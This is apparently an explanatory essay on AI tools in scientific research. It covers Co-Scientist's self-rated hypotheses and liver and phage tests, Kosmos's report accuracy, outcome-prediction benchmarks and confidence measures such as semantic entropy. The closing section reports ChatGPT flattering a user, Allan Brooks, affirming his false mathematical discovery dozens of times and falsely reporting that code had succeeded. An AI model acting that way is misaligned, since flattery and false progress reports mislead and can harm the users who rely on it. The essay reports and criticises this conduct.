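Aaronson needed only minutes to test each of GPT-5's suggestions, but a biologist may need months of laboratory work to test a hypothesis from a model. Google and several academic groups did such tests for the AI co-scientist, a system for generating hypotheses that Google presented in early 2025. They tried it on leukaemia, liver disease and the spread of antibiotic resistance. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues published the full account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in *Nature* in May 2026.

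### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents built on Gemini works on it:

1. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists.
2. A reflection agent reviews them. Giving this agent web search stopped the system from producing ideas that seemed new but were implausible.
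3. A proximity agent works out which hypotheses are closely related.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, again through a simulated debate, and picks a winner.
5. An evolution agent refines the hypotheses, while a meta-review agent gives feedback on the whole process.

The wins and losses feed an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. In chess, the expected score of player A against player B is

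1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

where the *R*s are their ratings, so a lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76%. In chess the board decides who has won. Here a language model decides, and when it compares two false hypotheses, one of them still gains points.

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and found that its hypotheses were rated higher the longer it worked. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, its hypotheses also came to be rated above the best guesses of the experts who had set the goals. But the system produced these ratings itself, so the results show only that its hypotheses improved by its own criteria.

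The experts were less impressed. For 11 of the goals, they ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

### Scores before and after the work

Experts who rate a proposal have to imagine how the work would turn out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared such ratings for human-written and model-written ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they compared ratings from before and after people carried out the ideas.

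In the 2024 study, 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 compared with 6.61), but that difference could easily be chance.

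Most of the human writers came up with their idea specifically for the study, so the study did not compare the agent's ideas with their best ones. Of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on each topic, only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

For the 2025 study, 43 researchers each received one of the ideas at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether a person or a model had supplied the idea. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

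The later reviewers could look at results, whereas a proposal can't show whether a method beats a simple existing one or whether the gain holds on a second dataset. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because reviewers should be able to judge novelty from the proposal. Perhaps a method that sounds unusual in outline looks more familiar once someone has specified every step.

The size of the drop is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because the study covered only 43 projects in one field and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The reviewers' problem is likely to last longer, because it depends on how much anyone can judge from a proposal. Models and experts gave all their ratings of Co-Scientist's ideas at the proposal stage.

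### Three targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue, and doctors have few drugs for it. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes in the disease. These changes affect how cells use their genes without altering the genetic sequence. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein. For comparison, Peltz reviewed the literature himself and chose two other targets.

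The group tested drugs against all five on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. They added a protein that triggers scarring, together with a drug, and measured the glow of a fluorescent marker in the cells that make collagen, the main material of scars. Three drugs already known to block scarring also did so here, which shows that the test could detect an effective drug. The table gives the results from Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*.

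| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 (vorinostat, an approved cancer drug) | Reduced scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | All reduced scarring |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | No reduction, and toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No reduction |

Co-Scientist got two of three targets right, or four of five drugs, and Peltz got neither of two right. Counting by target is fairer because the three BRD4 drugs all test the same idea.

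This result is encouraging, but the comparison is weak. Two of the five targets worked, and both were among the three Co-Scientist chose. If Co-Scientist and Peltz were equally good at choosing, this would still happen 30% of the time (in 3 of the 10 possible arrangements). Peltz is also only one expert, and another might have chosen differently.

The BRD4 hypothesis was sensible but not new. Ning Ding and colleagues had reported in 2015 that JQ1, one of the three BRD4 drugs, reduced liver fibrosis in mice. Peltz had similar grounds for choosing EZH2, since drugs against it had worked in two mouse models. Only one of the two targets succeeded in the organoids, and neither the model nor the expert could have predicted which from the mouse studies alone.

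The organoid results also don't show what would happen in a patient. The researchers added each drug at the same time as the trigger, so they tested whether it prevents scars, but most patients already have scars when they see a doctor. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes suitably limited wording for such results: the system generated candidates that received support in laboratory tests under expert guidance.

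Google went further at the launch, stating that all the approaches suggested for liver fibrosis had shown promise, as Muvija M reported for Reuters. That may have been an honest account of early tests. But by May 2025 the Stanford group had posted a preprint, *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract gives the count as two out of three. A year later, a figure caption in the *Nature* paper still read "All hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified". People wrote that caption, and it overstates a result that was already good.

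### A hypothesis that matched an unpublished result

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. José Penadés of Imperial College London studies stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread using parts from phages. cf-PICIs carry genes for a head but not a tail, yet they are found in very different species.

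Penadés, his colleague Tiago Costa and their teams found that the heads leave the cell without tails and then pick up loose ones from various phages, so the same DNA can enter whichever species the tail fits. The experiments appeared in *Cell* that November (He, Patkowski et al., 2025).

Before publication, the two scientists gave Co-Scientist the question without the answer. Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to widen their host range (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*). Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether the system had accessed his computer, which it had not.

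Much of the answer was already in print, however. The title of an earlier paper from Penadés's group says that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails". Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023) reported there that cf-PICIs make their own heads, need only a tail from a phage, and occur in both major groups of bacteria. The paper was free to read. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Co-Scientist also received the scientists' introduction and list of references. It still had to add that the tails could come from many different phages.

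The question of how cf-PICIs spread across species was itself a further hint. A researcher who knows that tails determine the host, and that these elements take only tails, has few explanations left to consider.

But the people who knew the 2023 paper best had missed this step for years. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés explains that his group had always assumed that whatever left the cell was a complete, infectious particle. Co-Scientist was not limited by that assumption. It also advised looking at two proteins, the adapter and the connector, which the team already knew determine which tail a head can use.

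Penadés adds that it supplied only "the final picture". It did not describe how the heads and tails come together, and its output lacked many of the new concepts in the team's paper. Penadés's group has begun to test another of its suggestions, that cf-PICIs might also move by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) states that the insight would have saved the team years. It might have saved the time they spent on a wrong assumption, but they would still have needed the experiments. Without those, the top hypothesis would have been one of five, supported only by a model's ranking. The essay also describes the finding as superbugs acquiring tails from viruses, but the heads made by cf-PICIs, not the bacteria, acquire the tails.

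Like First Proof, this was a well-designed test because the answer was unpublished. The scientists arrived at the design almost by accident. Costa first asked Co-Scientist how conjugation begins, a question open for about 70 years, and got five hypotheses that would have taken many months to test. Penadés then suggested asking it a question they had already answered.

But this was a single question, and one success is compatible with almost any success rate. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the Google study was "more of a showcase paper" that left out many technical details, and that other scientists could not readily replicate it without working with Google.

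### Kosmos: sound calculations, weaker conclusions

The company Edison Scientific introduced Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and for up to 12 hours many agents analyse the data, search the literature and pool their findings. In an average run they write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. The system then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication.

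Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked independent scientists to judge 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers behind a statement and had to repeat the analysis in their own way or find support in the literature. This is a stricter check than following the system's own reasoning. The statement counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

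| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation, combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

One of the paper's examples shows how a correct analysis can lead to an unsafe conclusion. Researchers who had found that cooling protects mouse brains from injury gave Kosmos measurements of the chemicals in cooled and normal brains. Its figures for the 15 most affected chemicals nearly matched those in the team's unpublished analysis. Like the team, it concluded that cooled cells recycle more of the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

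Kosmos then ruled out the possibility that the cells were also making more of these building blocks from scratch. But the data contained only the amount of each chemical at one moment, and finding out how fast cells make something requires measurements over time. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is not definitive.

They suggest that interpretations scored badly because Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, but it can still be too small to matter or irrelevant to the question. The outside scientists also noticed that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims.

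For a reader, the overall figure of 79.4% is a little misleading. Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims, of which about five would be wrong at that rate, and the weakest claims are the ones that explain what the rest mean. Suppose that a conclusion depends on two data analyses, one statement from the literature and one interpretation. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

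0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 = 0.35

This rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 19 interpretations. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%.

A programmer can rerun the cited code and a librarian can look up the cited paper, but it makes sense to have interpretations checked by someone who knows the field well enough to think of other explanations. Seven research groups estimated that a full run did about six months of their work. About a fifth of that work is wrong, so some of the time saved has to be spent finding the errors.

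Testing a hypothesis on new data is more informative than reanalyzing the data it came from. In one run, Kosmos examined a part of the mouse brain that is especially vulnerable in old age and proposed that neurons there lose proteins called flippases, which leaves an "eat-me" signal on their surface and leads immune cells to remove them. Mitchener and colleagues found a weaker form of the same gene activity pattern in another group's mouse data and a comparable trend in people with early Alzheimer's disease. These findings make the pattern more credible, but researchers would need to block or restore flippases to show that losing them causes the removal.

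### Hit rates when failures go unreported

Suppose that one in five of a system's ideas is right, and that 20 laboratories test three ideas each. The chance that a given laboratory gets at least two successes is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

About two of the 20 laboratories will therefore do as well as Co-Scientist did on liver fibrosis. If only those two publish, the published success rate will be at least 67%, while the real rate is 20%. This gap doesn't require any dishonesty, because the other 18 laboratories had less to write about.

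Collections of success stories have the same problem. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that teams were using Co-Scientist on questions from plant immunity to antimicrobial resistance, and *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) described more uses on Google's blog in June. Because the developer chose these examples, they show that scientists find the system useful for something, but not how often it is right.

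Selection can also happen within a single project. The Kosmos paper presents seven discoveries. It mentions that for three of them, preliminary runs on differently prepared data led to different results, but it does not show those results. Readers can't tell how many runs it took to get the seven discoveries.

It can even happen within a single run. Kosmos linked a genetic variant that protects against type 2 diabetes to a protein called ATF3. It had searched several databases for signs that any of 12 candidate proteins controls the genes near the variant. One match had a *p*-value of 0.042, meaning that a match at least this strong would occur 4.2% of the time if there were no real link. But with 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Unless the *p*-value was already corrected for the number of tests, it is very weak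 evidence. The outside data that Mitchener and colleagues cite in support concern a gene near the variant and do not bear on ATF3.

A fair hit rate divides the successes by all the ideas chosen for testing, including those whose tests failed or never finished. It also helps to know how many ideas the system generated and who chose which ones to test. In the leukaemia study, experts reviewed Co-Scientist's suggestions before any drug reached the laboratory, so they deserve part of the credit for the successes. People who test the system's ideas without such a review would probably have a lower hit rate.

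Even a complete count needs a baseline. A success rate of two in three is much more impressive if one candidate in a hundred would have worked than if half of them would. The liver study used Peltz's two targets as its baseline. The studies by Si and colleagues used human ideas, and also had larger numbers, random assignment and reviewers who did not know the source of each idea. To distinguish reliably between a system that is right 40% of the time and experts who are right 20% of the time, researchers would have to test about 80 ideas from each. Each test takes several months, so few laboratories could test that many.

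Simulated experiments are an inexpensive way to get those numbers. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, used artificial worlds in which an agent has to discover a hidden law, such as an altered law of gravity, by choosing its own experiments. The program contains the law, so it can score every attempt. They found that in about a quarter of the failures of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small model, the agent had recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Other failures came from claims that the agent's data did not support. An agent may behave differently in a real laboratory, but real experiments rarely have such a full record of failures.

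In advance registration, researchers post a dated public list of their ideas before testing any of them, with the experiment planned for each and the result that will count as a success. If they register twelve ideas and later report on three, everyone can see that nine are missing. The researchers also can't loosen the criteria for success afterwards, for instance by counting a small effect in one type of cell. Registration does not improve a poor experiment, and a drug that passes a registered organoid test may still fail in patients. But a registered list that included DNMT1 would have made it harder to announce that every approach had shown promise.

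Google DeepMind is already paying independent scientists to test its agents' hypotheses in the laboratory, and gives them access to Co-Scientist. If it required them to register each hypothesis before testing it, along with a few chosen by people in the same field, the programme could measure the hit rate, which is missing from the success stories.

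## Predicting results before a study is run

A model can predict the outcome of an experiment in seconds. Its predictions would help a scientist decide what to test if the model's confidence showed which ones to trust. Two studies seem to disagree about whether it does. In one, models predicted neuroscience results better than neuroscientists did, and were right more often when they were more confident. In the other, ChatGPT judged most hypotheses to be true, including most of those that had failed.

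### Picking the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents a test called BrainBench, made from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. The researchers changed the results in each abstract but kept the background and methods. An altered abstract might report that activity in a brain region decreased when the study had found an increase. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one, so random guesses are right half the time.

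Fifteen open models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Galactica, averaged 81.4% accuracy on 200 pairs. The 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% when the researchers counted only those with the most expertise on each item.

Luo and colleagues did not ask the models which abstract was real. They calculated the choice from perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is for a given model:

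1. The model assigns a probability to each word of the abstract, given the words before it.
2. A program combines these probabilities into one number. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words.
3. The abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.
4. The difference between the two perplexities counts as its confidence.

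If the two versions have perplexities of 8.0 and 8.6, the model picks the first with a confidence of 0.6. If they have perplexities of 8.0 and 8.1, it picks the first with a confidence of only 0.1. The researchers sorted the pairs into 20 groups by confidence and found that accuracy rose with confidence for every model. This shows discrimination, so readers can use confidence to judge which predictions to trust more. The researchers call it calibration, but a perplexity difference is not a probability and can't be compared with a success rate.

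A model could also do well by remembering abstracts from its training text. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but has low perplexity is probably memorised. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts. The check is weak for papers that appear only once in the training text, because the ratio between the two measures was similar for articles known to be in that text and articles known to be absent. Better evidence is that a small model also beat the experts after the team trained it from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test items.

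Clumsy editing does not explain the scores either, since the models did much worse when they had only the sentences with the changed results, without the background and methods. But the models did not necessarily reason as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text did at least as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. The task is also easier than real forecasting, because the correct result is always one of two options.

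A follow-up study supports the use of confidence. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined the choices of people and Llama 2 models, giving more weight to choices made with more confidence. Adding a human improved every team of models, although the humans alone were less accurate than the models. Without confidence weighting, adding a human no longer helped reliably.

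### 719 hypotheses, ten times each

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, collected 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They repeated the prompt ten times for each hypothesis, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. They counted an answer as right if it matched the published finding.

Accuracy rose from 76.5% in 2024 to 80% in 2025. For hypotheses the original studies did not support, accuracy was only 13.6% in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025.

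These figures limit how many hypotheses can have been unsupported. Let *f* be their share. Even if GPT-5 mini had been right about every supported hypothesis, its accuracy would have been

(1 − *f*) + 0.164 × *f*

GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 0.80, so *f*, the share of hypotheses that were unsupported, can be at most 0.20/0.836, or 24%. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, no more than four points below GPT-5 mini. If fewer than 20% of the hypotheses were unsupported, the program would have scored higher than GPT-5 mini.

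Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% accuracy for chance and get 60%, assuming that a guesser would be right half the time. Adjusting instead for how often each answer occurs would give at most 23%.

Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, reports that ChatGPT gave identical answers for 73% of the hypotheses in 2025, but in the paper that figure is the share it got right all ten times. It got another 13.9% wrong all ten times, so its answers were identical for about 87%.

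When ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times, that answer was right 84% of the time. When its answers disagreed, only about 54% of them were right. But about 70% of all the wrong answers concerned hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong every time, so repeating the question could not have exposed those errors.

### Why the studies point different ways

| | BrainBench | Business hypotheses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
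| Task | Pick the real abstract from two | Call one statement true or false |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 80% |
| Score without any knowledge | 50% | At least 76%, by always answering "true" |
| Measure of confidence | Difference in perplexity | None, only agreement over ten answers |

The two accuracies are almost equal, but they aren't directly comparable because the base rates differ. Exactly half of the BrainBench abstracts are real. If half of the business hypotheses had been unsupported, GPT-5 mini would have scored at most 58% with the same behaviour.

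A forced choice between two hypotheses also removes the effect of any tendency to agree. Suppose a model gives supported hypotheses a 90% chance of being true and unsupported ones a 70% chance. If it is asked whether each hypothesis is true or false, it will answer "true" every time and recognise none of the unsupported ones. If it is asked which of a supported and an unsupported hypothesis is more likely, it will be right every time. Asking for probabilities instead of true-or-false answers would also reveal the difference.

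A scientist can apply this by describing two opposite results and asking the model which is more likely, instead of asking whether the expected result will occur. The scientist should also vary the order of the two results, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

Luo and colleagues read probabilities directly from the models, which requires access to the models' internal workings. They warn that answers in conversation may be less reliable. Versions trained for conversation also did worse on BrainBench than their base models. The two studies used different models and fields, so we can't tell how much each of these factors contributed.

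### Asking for a percentage

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) tested such estimates on biological hypotheses. One type was that a particular drug reduces a particular gene's activity in a particular cancer cell line. The model received up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some not, and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The correct answer came from an experiment that the model did not see, and half of the hypotheses were true.

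Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. But the probabilities themselves were poor, with Brier scores no better than the 0.25 a program would get by answering 50% every time.

The percentages were generally too low. ChatGPT erred in the opposite direction on the business hypotheses, as did the models that Michael and colleagues found to be overconfident on hard tasks. Low estimates may be sensible outside the test, where fewer than half of such hypotheses might be true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

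The models also overreacted to individual results. Suppose one experiment moves a model's estimate from 50% to 80%, or from odds of 1:1 to 4:1. If the model's updates are typically twice as large as they should be in log odds, the estimate should have risen only to 67%, or odds of 2:1.

Training can reduce these problems. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to improve its Brier score on such hypotheses. The best version reached 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. When the team trained the model on two kinds of biological data and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. A laboratory that cannot train a model could record the model's percentages, compare them with later results and rescale them. Rescaling improved calibration almost as much as training did, but it cannot improve the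 ranking.

Models scored lower when they had to predict the results of whole experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, based on papers published after March 2025. The models, the newest from late 2025, answered without web search. They got between 14% and 26% right, while experts got about 20%. Many questions required a number or a written explanation, so these scores are not comparable with BrainBench's.

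Each model and expert also rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable the outcome was without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% when they gave the lowest rating to about 80% when they gave the highest. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave. But the models did better on questions that experts had rated as predictable, so the experts' ratings predicted whether a model's answer was right better than the model's own ratings did.

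### Predicting the size of an effect

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the size of effects in 70 survey experiments by simulating how Americans would respond. They calculated the predicted effects by comparing simulated responses to different versions of each survey, and found a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. According to the published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

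GPT-4 nevertheless systematically overestimated the effects, an error that a high correlation can hide. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too large. A researcher who used these predictions to decide how many participants to recruit would recruit too few.

Newer models make the opposite mistake in machine learning. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested 288 ideas for changing existing programs, about half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. The best of five models, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. But all five underestimated large changes. For a typical large improvement, Claude Opus 5.5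 predicted only about 60% of the actual gain.

Such forecasts can still help a researcher choose what to try first. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest would improve on an average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would. But the model's forecasts explained 94% of the variation in results for a program that detects abusive comments and 39% for one that identifies dog breeds. A researcher with a new task would not know in advance how accurate the forecasts would be.

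Small models can also forecast well if they are trained on past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that 8-billion-parameter models trained this way beat much larger ones at picking the better of two research ideas.

### Repeating the question and grouping the answers

A user can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times in separate conversations. If the answers contradict each other, some must be wrong. Counting the contradictions is easy for true-or-false questions but harder for answers written as sentences, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

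Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second program compares the answers. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program calculates the share *p* of answers in each group.
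4. It adds up −*p* × log₂ *p* over all the groups. The total is the semantic entropy, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread out.

One of their examples is the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. A model sometimes named this target correctly and sometimes named a different mutant, G12D. The counts below are invented.

| Ten answers about the drug's target | Semantic entropy | Correct answers |
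|---|---|---|
| G12C ten times, in different words | 0 | 10 |
| G12C six times, G12D three times, another protein once | 1.30 | 6 |
| Ten different proteins | 3.32 | 1 at most |
| G12D ten times | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the calculation is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 1.30.

Across 30 combinations of question sets and models (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old), semantic entropy had a discrimination of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The program that groups answers by meaning can also make mistakes. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put them in separate groups because the year does not imply the day.

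For longer texts, the method splits the text into individual claims. A model then writes questions that each claim would answer, and the original model answers them several times. A scientist could use this to find the least reliable statements in a page of advice, though it takes many more calls to the model than writing the advice did.

### Mistakes that come out the same every time

The last row of the table has the same entropy as the first, although every answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. It does not detect errors that the model learned from its training text.

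Agreement between answers is convincing only if the answers are independent. GPT-5 mini was wrong all ten times it judged the same business hypothesis for 13.9% of the hypotheses. If each answer had a separate 20% chance of error, this would happen about once in ten million cases. The ten answers came from the same model, so they were closer to one answer repeated than to ten independent ones. Schwartz found that different models can also share gaps.

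This problem can be much worse in models trained to act as assistants. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) sampled ten new answers to each question that such models had got wrong with high confidence. In 68.4% of cases, the models gave the same invented answer all ten times. Semantic entropy had a discrimination score of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 after assistant training, barely better than chance.

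Semantic entropy also has trouble with common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had a discrimination of only 0.58 on questions that people often get wrong, and concluded that it detects uncertainty rather than incorrectness. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that semantic entropy compares an answer with the other answers the model might give, which doesn't measure how accurate any of them is.

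### Easy questions, sixteen attempts

Current models still make both kinds of error on questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 sets of four similar questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models each question six times and calculated how often a model would be right on all of several attempts. The last column below shows how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each.

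| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they were right all 16 times for only 86% of the sets. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from questions on which its results varied between tries.

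GPT-6.2 Astra almost always repeated its errors. It was wrong 2.2% of the time on one try and wrong four times in a row 2.1% of the time, so repeating a question would have exposed almost none of its mistakes. Repetition would have helped much more with GPT-6 Luna, which often got a question right on one try and wrong on another.

Changing the question revealed more, because when the 12 best models failed any of the four questions in a set, they usually failed only one. A scientist can therefore test a model on a similar problem with a known answer, as Penadés did with Co-Scientist. A wrong answer is a warning, but the model could still fail on the scientist's own problem after solving the similar one, so a correct answer is only weak reassurance.

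These error rates are higher than a user would see on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters more for a scientist who uploads a graph than for one who asks about a hypothesis.

The models usually gave wrong answers without hedging. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures do not show that a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

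## When people defer to a fluent answer

In May 2025, Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times for a reality check on a mathematical discovery he had made with its help. Each time, it replied that the discovery was real. But he asked in the same long conversation, so each reply drew on what came before.

Brooks, then 47, worked as a recruiter near Toronto and had no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints the investigation in which Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times analysed his transcript of more than 3,000 pages. The conversation began with a question about pi. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, called this "incredibly insightful". Within days he had a theory called chronoarithmics, in which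 numbers change over time.

He doubted it from the start. On the first night he told ChatGPT that he had not finished high school and asked whether he sounded delusional. It replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. A week later he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it answered that he was "deep in the woods of something real" (Milton 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

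Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to break standard encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Schwartz caught false reports of this kind because he could have done the physics himself, but Brooks had no training in cryptography. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, noticed that it mixed precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words. He also thought the problem was harder to see because such replies are long, polished and often set out in numbered lists.

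ChatGPT urged Brooks to write to security agencies and specialists, and he did. Hardly anyone answered. ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious, which made the experts' silence seem to support the theory.

Brooks asked a second model, Gemini, about the theory twice. The first time he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that if the theory held up, it would be the work of an almost unprecedented mind. On 24 May he opened a new chat, described the theory as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he passed each model's replies to the other, until ChatGPT agreed that the results were not real.

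The reporters later gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the middle of the conversation and asked each for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Gemini therefore probably did better on 24 May because Brooks had started a new chat and asked a neutral question, not because its judgement was better. Brooks came up with that test himself, and it worked after 50 direct questions had failed.

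He has since sued OpenAI and works for a group that supports people with similar experiences. OpenAI designed GPT-5, released that August, to be less sycophantic, so the case is poor evidence of how often current models would do the same.

### Testing an apparent breakthrough

Scientists and science writers now receive many claimed discoveries made with AI. The former physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons argues in *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026) that the choice of recipient is informative. Physicists specialise so narrowly that only a few people can evaluate any given idea, and those people write the papers on the subject. Anyone who has read those papers knows whom to contact, so someone who writes instead to a journalist who has left physics has probably not read them and therefore lacks the knowledge to notice a mistake. This is evidence about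 the sender more than the idea, but it gives a busy reader a quick way to decide which messages to open.

The forum LessWrong has advice for the senders. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a writer who uses the name eggsyntax lists warning signs, including a long conversation, newly invented terms and a model that praises the user as well as the idea. The recommended test is similar to what Brooks did:

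1. Open a different leading model with its memory and personalisation switched off.
2. Decide how much weight to give its answer before seeing it.
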